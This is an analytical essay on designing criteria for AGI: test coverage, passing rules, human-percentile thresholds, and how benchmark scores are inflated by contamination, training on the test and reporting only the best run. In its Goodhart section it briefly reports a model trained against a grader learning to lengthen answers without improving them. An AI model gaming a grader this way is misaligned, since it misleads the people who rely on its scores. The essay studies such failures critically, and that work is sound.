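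A bundle of four tests does badly by this measure. In two dimensions, the best arrangement puts one test in the middle of each quarter of the square, so δ is 0.25 and the guaranteed score is only 0.4. In three dimensions, there is no guarantee. Each test can be less than 0.5 away from only one of the cube's eight corners, so at least four corners are 0.5 or more from every test. The formula then gives at most 0.9 − 1, which is below zero.

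All of this assumes an *L* of 1, which may be far too low. Nguyen describes AI systems that solve research-level mathematics problems but also answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in an arithmetic problem greatly changed models' scores. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on one task and 0.2 on another that is only 0.05 away. Then *L* is at least 15, and the same guarantee needs at least 75 tests per dimension, or about 32 million in four dimensions. Uneven abilities therefore lower a system's average and also make its good scores less informative about neighbouring tasks.

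Chojecki's supporting theorem is narrower than the guarantee. It assumes that scoring rules are smooth and proves that any two that agree on a dense set of simple cases agree everywhere. His formal definition of distance also depends partly on how the system's own scores are distributed on each battery. An evaluator would therefore have to run the system on an untested battery to find out how close that battery is to a tested one, which would make the guarantee unnecessary. To use the rule in practice, evaluators would need to judge distance from the content of the tasks, and nobody has shown that performance varies smoothly with distance measured that way.

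### Tests designed around human mistakes

A good exam for people can be short because people misunderstand things in predictable ways, and examiners choose questions that catch those mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the haiku as an example. Someone who thinks its lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

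Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people hold, right or wrong. A keystone set is a smallest possible set of questions that separates *f*\* from every other interpretation in *F*ₕ, so a person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept.

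Models have their own set of interpretations, *F*ₗ. The exam works for models too if every misunderstanding in *F*ₗ is also in *F*ₕ, the set for people. But a model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does may still pass, because nobody designed the questions to catch that misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

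They looked for it with 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Anyone who can define a concept clearly should be able to use it, they reasoned, so they gave the models three further kinds of task:

- In classification, the model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. The failure rate after a correct definition was 55%, on a scale where 100% is as bad as guessing. Since guessing gets half of these questions wrong, the models were actually wrong about 28% of the time.
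- In generation, the model had to produce an example that met certain constraints, such as a game with a given number of players. It failed 40% of the time.
- In editing, the model had to change something so that it did or did not fit the concept. It failed 40% of the time here as well.

Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding it. To address this, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer exams that also required correct answers to some classification questions, and found only modest improvement. But their standard for understanding was strict. A model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and one that got each right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

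The study also has no human comparison group. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would write a bad one, and we would say that they lack skill, not that they misunderstand what a sonnet is. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that an informed person would not make, such as GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failing to produce a rhyme, but examples cannot show how much more often models fail than people do.

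A separate check avoids part of this problem. The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to judge what it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04, so this kind of inconsistency was already rare in some models of the time. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so its failure rates are a poor guide to systems released at the end of 2026.

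The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. Both Metaculus questions include exams of a kind designed for people, and the weakly general one sets its SAT standard as a percentile of human test takers. We can trust a person at the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics to work out whether two discounts are better than one, but we would have to check whether a machine with the same score could. Assembling a model car depends less on this sort of inference because the test is itself a practical task, but it still gives little information about whether the system could assemble a wardrobe.

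### Choosing tests that measure generality

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns explains two ways to look for it. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to think either benchmark measures mathematics in particular. Both may measure only how good a model is at benchmarks. The very high correlations between machine scores therefore cast doubt on claims that a bundle measures several separate abilities.

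In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that benchmarks advertised as "general" lack construct validity. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

They found a similar mixture in real benchmarks. The creators of GLUE, a test of general language understanding, asked colleagues for suggestions and narrowed the 30 they received to eight or nine tasks, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats. No theory of language guided the choice, and the benchmark barely tested how models handle negation. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, took its categories from a dictionary database built for another purpose. About 45% of its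 images came from the United States and about 1% from China.

Raji and colleagues were writing about general vision and general language, and deliberately set AGI aside. An AGI bundle is meant to support a much bigger claim, usually with fewer tasks. The Metaculus bundles also look like collections of things that were already available: a chatbot prize, some published exams, an Atari game and a model car. This is reasonable because a forecasting question needs tests that people can score without argument, but being easy to score does not make a test representative.

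Raji and colleagues conclude that adding more tests is not the answer, because no finite dataset can capture general ability. This goes too far. A poll of a thousand people can describe a country of millions if the pollsters choose them at random. GLUE lacked a sound method for choosing its tests, and people who build bundles can improve how they choose tests.

Choosing tests at random would help a great deal. If a system can do a fraction *p* of all the tasks that matter, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen tasks is *pⁿ*. A system that can do only 47% of them has a 5% chance of passing four out of four, so four passes are weak evidence of general ability. If a system passed all 59 of 59 random tests, we could say with 95% confidence that it can do at least 95% of tasks. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many dimensions the tasks vary along, because the conclusion is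 only about the proportion of tasks the system can do. Chojecki's guarantee needs so many more tests because it covers every task. After 59 random passes, a system might still fail every task in the remaining 5%, which could include something important.

Even without random selection, an author who can run only four tests should prefer ones on which existing models' scores correlate weakly, since a test that correlates at 0.98 with another adds almost no information. The tests should also cover abilities that examiners of humans never bother to check, such as remembering last week's work. Pairing an exam question with a task that uses the same idea would catch many potemkins. Raji and colleagues also recommend sets of test items that cover a problem systematically, studies of the kinds of error a system makes, and ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it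 contributes.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, would rather give up on measuring general ability and test for particular jobs, with rules set by people who know the work and new examples generated each time. They point to the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In a laboratory puzzle about which food to eat first, it found the best solution faster than chimpanzees and one researcher's four-year-old daughter, because its way of life had prepared it for that kind of choice. They also cite an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer. A court made the airline pay, and Saxon and colleagues doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the mistake.

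A company that needs a customer service agent can follow this advice, but a forecaster who asks about AGI cannot, because that question is about breadth. The forecaster could draw a random sample of such job-specific tests, but would first have to choose a list of jobs and decide how much each one counts. Those choices raise the same disagreement about what "general" means that the bundle was supposed to avoid.

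## Setting the passing rule: all tests, most tests or an average

A list of tests becomes a criterion only when its author also sets a passing rule. Both Metaculus questions require a system to pass all four tests, a rule called a conjunction. An author could instead require at least *k* of the *n* tests, such as eight out of ten, or set a threshold for the average score.

An average is a compensatory rule, because a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. Requiring a pass on every test is non-compensatory, so a system that fails the Atari game fails the whole bundle, however well it does in the exams. A *k*-of-*n* rule is between the two, because it allows a fixed number of failures, however low the scores on those tests.

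### What a stricter rule costs

Suppose a bundle has ten independent tests. A strong system has a 90% chance of passing each one, and a mediocre system has a 50% chance.

| Passing rule | Strong system passes | Mediocre system passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 0.1% |
| At least nine | 74% | 1.1% |
| At least eight | 93% | 5.5% |
| At least seven | 99% | 17% |

Requiring a system to pass every test screens out the mediocre system all but about one time in 1,000, but it also rejects the strong one about two times in three. If two failures are allowed, the strong system nearly always passes, and the mediocre one passes about one time in 18. A pass is then weaker evidence that a system is strong, with a likelihood ratio of 17 instead of about 360.

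A failure, however, is much better evidence under the eight-of-ten rule than under a rule that requires all ten tests. The mediocre system is more than 13 times as likely as the strong one to fail the eight-of-ten rule. It is only about one and a half times as likely to fail the stricter rule, so failing it is very weak evidence. An author who wants to be sure when AGI has arrived should therefore lean towards the strict rule, and one who wants to be sure when it has not should lean towards the lenient one.

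These figures assume one attempt at each test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties, warns that a model can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. If developers may try each test three times and keep the best result, the mediocre system's chance on each test rises from 50% to 87.5%, and its chance of passing all ten rises from 0.1% to 26%. The criteria should therefore say how many attempts count, since unlimited attempts would make even a strict rule much easier to meet.

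The choice of rule matters less when the tests overlap, because a system that passes one tends to pass the rest. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between models' scores on eight benchmarks, though part of that reflects the difference between strong and mediocre models. The rule matters most for a bundle of very different tests, which also gives the best evidence of generality.

### From the average to the weakest score

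A widely cited criterion that uses an average comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It gave them ten domains, each worth 10% of an overall "AGI score". Here are their results as percentages of full marks in each domain:

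| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's average but still scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which shares an author with the definition, explains why. A model can use a very long text within a session, which looks like memory, but after training it learns nothing that lasts beyond that session.

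These scores illustrate how the rules differ, but they are old and a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the same published scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average can make a system look general even if it completely lacks an essential ability. He replaces the average with the generalized mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

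((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean. As *p* goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, because the lowest score, raised to a large negative power, produces by far the largest term.

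For example, take a system that scores 90 on one test and 10 on another. Its average is 50, its geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean is 18. At *p* = −10 the generalized mean is 10.7, and as *p* goes to −∞ it approaches 10, the lower score. If every test has the same threshold, a system passes all of them exactly when its lowest score reaches that threshold. An eight-of-ten rule depends only on the third-lowest score, so it would make no difference under that rule whether GPT-5's memory score was zero or 29.

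Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the current figure. He reports a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of zero. He also averages the height of the curve from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, calls the result the area under the curve, and recommends it as the best single summary. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

The 16% is less informative than it looks because it depends on an arbitrary number. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. With ten domains, making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the result to 8%. If GPT-5 scored 1% on memory storage instead of zero, its geometric mean would be 39%. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its average would be only three points higher,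 at 61%, but its geometric mean would be 55%.

The area under the curve has the same problem, because half of it covers negative exponents, where a single zero pulls the result close to zero. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would average 90% but score only about 38% on this measure. Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But the share of puzzles solved and the area under a curve are different quantities, so the match may be a coincidence.

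His broader point, that the rule can change the verdict, is right. He lists 17 benchmark scores that Google published for several models from 2025. On those scores, GPT-5.1 averages 58.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 56.5%. The harmonic mean reverses the order, with Claude at 17% and GPT-5.1 at 11%. The biggest cause is a set of hard contest problems in mathematics, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. The harmonic mean is very sensitive to scores near zero, so this 0.6-point difference affects it more than a gap of almost 33 points on a test of understanding computer screens (3.5% for GPT-5.1 and 36.2% for Claude).

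The weakest score also depends on how finely an evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores zero in one of its ten domains, but Hendrycks and colleagues split those domains into 47 narrower abilities, and it scores zero in 18 of these, including rhythm and reaction time. A rule that requires passing every test would be far harder to meet with the 47 abilities than with the ten domains, even though both sets cover the same abilities overall.

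### Eight out of ten

The clearest example of a *k*-of-*n* rule for AGI is a bet. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks are at three levels:

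- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film well enough to laugh at the right moments, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without invented facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
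- Four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The rule allows two failures but is still very demanding. A system that does the six easier tasks still needs two of the last four, whereas most people would manage four tasks in total. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A rule that allows some failures can easily be harder to meet than one that allows none, if its tests are harder.

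A clarification to the proof task suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to convert all 20. A system with a 95% chance on each paper would pass the task only 36% of the time.

Marcus used the list in September 2026 to reject Jensen Huang's claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He thought Astra met only one or two of the ten conditions, according to the news summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. He has an obvious stake in the answer, and nobody has to settle it yet. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide, and it can count a task as feasible at modest cost even if no one has built a system to do it.

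There is some evidence that the count was too low, or soon would be. The AGI Society reports that a more capable internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra formalised and verified it. Astra's work matches the proof task, but for one proof instead of 20, and the discovery of the proof is relevant to the Nobel-calibre task. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but only 54 people took part and the models have changed a lot since.

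Press coverage has sometimes confused this list with the ten-domain definition. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) presents the ten tasks as a concrete version of what a "well-educated adult" can do, and quotes the economist Basil Halperin as saying that AI has "absolutely" not reached that standard. But the list is older than the definition, and very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so Brundage could lose his bet even if a system matched such an adult in all ten domains.

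Forrester reached the opposite verdict on Astra with a much shorter list of criteria, which it named in August 2025: learning new skills, building software tools, and collaborating with people and machines. It judged Astra just over the threshold on the first two and called it AGI. Astra was weaker at collaboration, but Forrester considered this good enough for the first of its four stages of AGI. If Forrester had specified in advance that a system must fully meet all three thresholds, Astra would not have qualified on the same findings.

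### How good is good enough on each test

The passing rule also changes how hard a threshold is to meet. Suppose the threshold on each of ten tests is the human median, and people's scores on different tests correlate at 0.5, which is about the usual figure. Half of all people would have an average score above the median, but only 27% would beat the median on at least eight tests, and only 9% on all ten.

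These percentages follow from a simple model in which a person's score on each of ten tests is a part specific to that test minus a general handicap that affects all ten. The specific parts and the handicap have the same spread. A person beats the median on a test when the specific part is larger than the handicap. The handicap is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven quantities, which are the ten specific parts and the handicap itself. A person beats the median on all ten tests only if the handicap is the smallest of the eleven, which has a 1 in 11 chance. To beat it on at least eight tests, the handicap has to be among the smallest three, which has a 3 in 11 chance.

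A typical person would not beat the median on every test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes two possible results for an AI system, one above the median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. In the same model, with normally distributed scores, only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

The Metaculus questions mix different standards of human performance. The weakly general one is supposed to be easy for a college-educated person, yet it requires an SAT score at the 75th percentile of test takers. The general one includes tasks that at least some humans can do, but not necessarily the same humans, so someone who can build the model car may be bad at interview-level programming. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to avoid requiring a superhuman combination of everyone's skills, but their requirement of full marks in every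 domain would exclude many educated adults, such as those who have forgotten calculus.

A passing rule can also combine a minimum score on every test with a minimum average. For MMLU, the general Metaculus question originally required at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. The 75% minimum limits how much high scores in other subjects can compensate for a low one. A system could still pass with 75% in up to 22 subjects if it had perfect scores in the rest.

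The floor also has a drawback: a system must reach 75% in all 57 subjects, so an unlucky selection of questions in one subject can fail it. Suppose that each subject had 100 questions, and that a system could answer 80% of all the questions an examiner might set in each of its ten weakest subjects. Its chance of scoring below 75% would be about 9% in each of those subjects, and about 60% in at least one of the ten.

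A high enough required average also sets a minimum score on each test. If *n* tests count equally and the required average is *T*, the lowest possible score on any one of them is 1 − *n*(1 − *T*). An average of 100% requires a perfect score on every test. With 57 subjects and a required average of 90%, the formula gives a negative number, so the average alone sets no minimum for any particular subject. With ten domains, a 95% average requires at least 50% in every domain, so a system with no long-term memory could not reach it. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a public model will exceed 95% on the ten-domain score by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on the Khoja and Hiscott article, he later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

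An average also needs a fixed set of tests. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* describes a popular index that averages four equally weighted categories. When version 4.0 came out, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, even though models had not become worse. If a forecasting question had used a score of 70 without naming a version, it would have been unclear which version applied.

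### The last test sets the date

If a system must pass every test, it succeeds only when it passes the last one, however little that test has to do with general intelligence. If AI can easily pass the exams and the conversation test by 2027 but robots cannot build the model car until 2035, the general Metaculus question resolves in 2035. Forecasters who expect this are in effect predicting when robotics will advance. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks off their list because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

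The expected date for passing all the tests is later than the date for any one of them, even if no single test is expected to take especially long. If a system has an even chance of passing each of four independent tests by the end of 2028, its chance of passing all four by then is about 6%. If any three were enough, the chance would be about 31%. For an even chance of passing all four, it would need about an 84% chance on each. A late median for the bundle therefore does not necessarily mean that forecasters expect slow progress on every test.

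### Whether every ability is essential

The case for requiring a system to pass every test is that some abilities cannot make up for the lack of others. A system that reasons very well but forgets each night what it learned that day could not take over a job that takes months to learn, even if it got better at calculus. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system may be only as strong as its weakest part. Fourati makes the same argument from engineering, where one component can limit a whole machine, and from psychology, where poor working memory can limit reasoning.

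A strict rule also needs no weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-domain definition with taking its domains from an existing theory, so that nobody can quietly narrow the list to suit a particular system. But it notes that the evaluator still chooses the weights and the method of combining scores. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and reducing the other weights equally would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 51%.

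Requiring a pass on every test would exclude some people. A blind person might get no marks for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, which is roughly GPT-5's deficit. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Whether he counts as generally intelligent depends on whether "general" refers to reasoning or to the range of things a person can do, and no passing rule can settle that.

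The choice of abilities to test also matters much more under a strict rule. One version of the theory behind the ten domains has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that were physical or sensory. If they had kept smell as an eleventh domain, a system that cannot smell would have lost about nine points at most under an average, but it would have failed under a rule that requires passing every domain.

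The argument about weak links supports requiring every essential ability, not every test. Long-term memory may well be essential, but playing Montezuma's Revenge is not, and a system can fail one game for reasons unrelated to exploring or planning. An author can allow for this by giving three tests of each ability and requiring two passes out of three. With four abilities, this takes twelve tests instead of four. If the tests are independent, the strong system from the earlier example would pass the bundle 89% of the time, compared with 66% with one test per ability. The mediocre system would pass 6% of the time either way.

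## Guarding against training aimed at the tests

Once a bundle of tests is public, anyone can train a system specifically for those tests, whatever the passing rule. A pass then becomes weaker evidence of ability at anything else.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

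### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the law as a relationship between a goal *G* that nobody can observe directly and a metric *M* that people use in its place. For an AGI bundle, *G* is broad competence and *M* is the test results. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimizing for *M* can weaken its connection to *G*.

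Regressional Goodhart happens because every metric contains some error. In the simplest model, *M* is *G* plus random noise, so choosing the highest *M* tends to select for a large positive error as well as a high *G*. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 70% of the questions an examiner might set, and gives each version a fresh test of 100 questions. Any one version has a 16% chance of scoring 75% or more, but there is a 97% chance that at least one will. The highest score will typically be about 78%, even though all 20 versions are equally capable.

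How much damage this does depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same formula and finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in *G*, higher scores at the top of the range go with lower values of *G*. Test scores can have errors like that, since a leaked answer key can take a weak system to 100%.

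In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Suppose 5% of an exam's official answers are wrong. Among systems that score between 40% and 90%, those that know more score higher. But a system that answered every question correctly would score only 95%, so one that scores 100% has probably seen the answer key. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is hard to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

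Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a cause of the score without improving the goal to match. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils' results on two tests correlate, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If the teacher trains everyone in test-taking, the pupils no longer differ in that skill, and the correlation will probably fall. Something similar happens when developers train models with automatic graders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a grader that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. A model trained against this grader learns to write longer answers without making them better.

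Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. In the usual example, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A lab that wants the publicity of passing an AGI test has a similar incentive to train its system for the test.

### Copied questions, practice and the best run

A model's score can be misleadingly high because its training data contained the test questions or close copies (contamination), because its developer trained it on the same kind of task, or because the developer ran it many times and reported the best result. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others.

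The clearest way to look for contamination is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems released in 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models, and matched them to the originals by number of steps and size of answer.

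The new problems closely matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. So if a model did worse on the new set, difficulty was unlikely to be the reason.

Some models did worse, by up to 8%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Scores tended to drop more for models that were more likely to generate the original problems (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems. The scores of the leading models of 2024 hardly dropped.

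Contamination accounted for only part of these scores. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. An error of that size matters mainly for a system close to a threshold. The error could be much larger on an exam of facts, where memorising the answers is enough to pass.

Developers can also search their training data for copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks written for AI agents that use a computer's command line with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It can catch a reused or paraphrased problem, but it would not flag a training task that merely exercises the same skill, and developers have little reason to remove such a task.

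Practice of this kind can matter more than copying. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Their lead disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

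As a check, they used only the older models, split them into two groups, and gave one group the extra training. This produced a gap much like the original one, and training both groups further removed it again.

| Comparison, at equal computing power | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
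| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment helped separate practice from memorisation. On two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and the ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), the newer models had no significant lead. The standard method for these benchmarks checks which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When the researchers put the same questions in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice exams in general.

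Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, and they recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. Models that used more computing power still scored higher after this, so the scores reflected more than practice. But the remedy is designed for comparing models, and a bundle has a fixed threshold. Whoever designs a bundle could adapt the remedy by giving some clearly narrow models the same practice, testing them, and setting the threshold well above their scores.

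Choosing which result to report can make as much difference as training. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra on its latest benchmark, it published results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. A reader who saw only the top score would not know how much it depended on the setting. Resolution criteria can address this by requiring developers to name the settings in advance or publish every run.

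### Why more known tests don't help

Chollet objects to testing on a single task because developers can raise a system's skill at it with training data or built-in knowledge. He argues that adding more tasks "does not produce a qualitatively different kind of evaluation" if developers know the tasks beforehand, since they can do the same for each one.

He illustrates the use of data with a very simple learning program. It stores situations from a video game along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and plays the move that goes with it. The program can only handle situations close to ones it has stored, but with unlimited data it could master any video game. If a benchmark had forty games, the developer could store data for all forty, and the program would be no better at learning a forty-first.

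Real systems have come fairly close to this. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

The ARC competitions kept their test puzzles hidden, but entrants knew what kind of puzzle to expect and could prepare with hand-written operations or generated training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its newest benchmark, reports that the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. The 2025 winner reached 24% on a harder version by training a small model on artificially generated puzzles.

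Chollet therefore wants tests to be new to the developer as well as to the system. Thomas Evans's 1960s program ANALOGY, for example, could solve geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. But Evans had worked out how to solve such puzzles and coded the method himself, so the program's success showed his intelligence, not its own.

The argument has a gap if skills transfer. A developer who trains a system on a thousand tasks might end up with one that can do many others, in which case the training has produced some generality. In 2019 Chollet thought that the deep learning models of the time could handle only situations close to their training data. That view is harder to defend for recent models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem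 in mathematics whose solution cannot have been in the training data. Still, a high score on a known list of tasks doesn't show whether the training produced abilities beyond that list.

### When targeting the list is too expensive

The best defence of a bundle against targeted training is that training for every test separately may not be worth the money. Suppose there are *n* tests, training for each one separately costs *c*, and building a general system costs *C*. If *nc* is greater than *C*, a developer who wants to pass would do better to build the general system. Let *R* be the most that a pass is worth to anyone. If *nc* is greater than *R*, nobody has a reason to train for the tests separately.

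Four tests are far too few to meet the first condition. If, to use invented figures, targeting each test cost $20 million and building a general system cost $10 billion, targeting four tests would cost $80 million, and the list would need more than 500 tests before building a general system became cheaper. Each test would also have to measure a different skill, because practice for one multiple-choice exam helps with the next.

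A short list can still be safe if it is obscure, because *R* is then small. Nobody gains much by resolving a Metaculus question. On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a commenter doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from its training data just to meet Metaculus's criteria. If labs care that little about the criteria, they are unlikely to train a model specifically to meet them.

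Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) shows how an obscure test can reveal a weakness. Its researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated card-based game, up to 30 times in a row, with the rulebook and encouragement to take notes. The models started well below an experienced human player's score of 20 out of 21 and did not improve. Epoch AI thinks that focused training could plausibly raise the scores and that AI companies have probably not prioritized it. The human score is based on one person's recollections, and all three models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

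But the tests on an obscure list can themselves be famous. Labs already train their models for mathematics and programming because customers pay for those skills, so they would spend much of the money needed to pass the exams in the Metaculus bundles anyway. This training helps much less with the model car and Montezuma's Revenge.

The Metaculus list may also not stay obscure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading labs included ARC scores in their official model documentation in 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was using a score on ARC's newest benchmark to announce the AGI era, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If people came to treat the Metaculus list as the accepted test for AGI, passing it would be worth a great deal to a lab.

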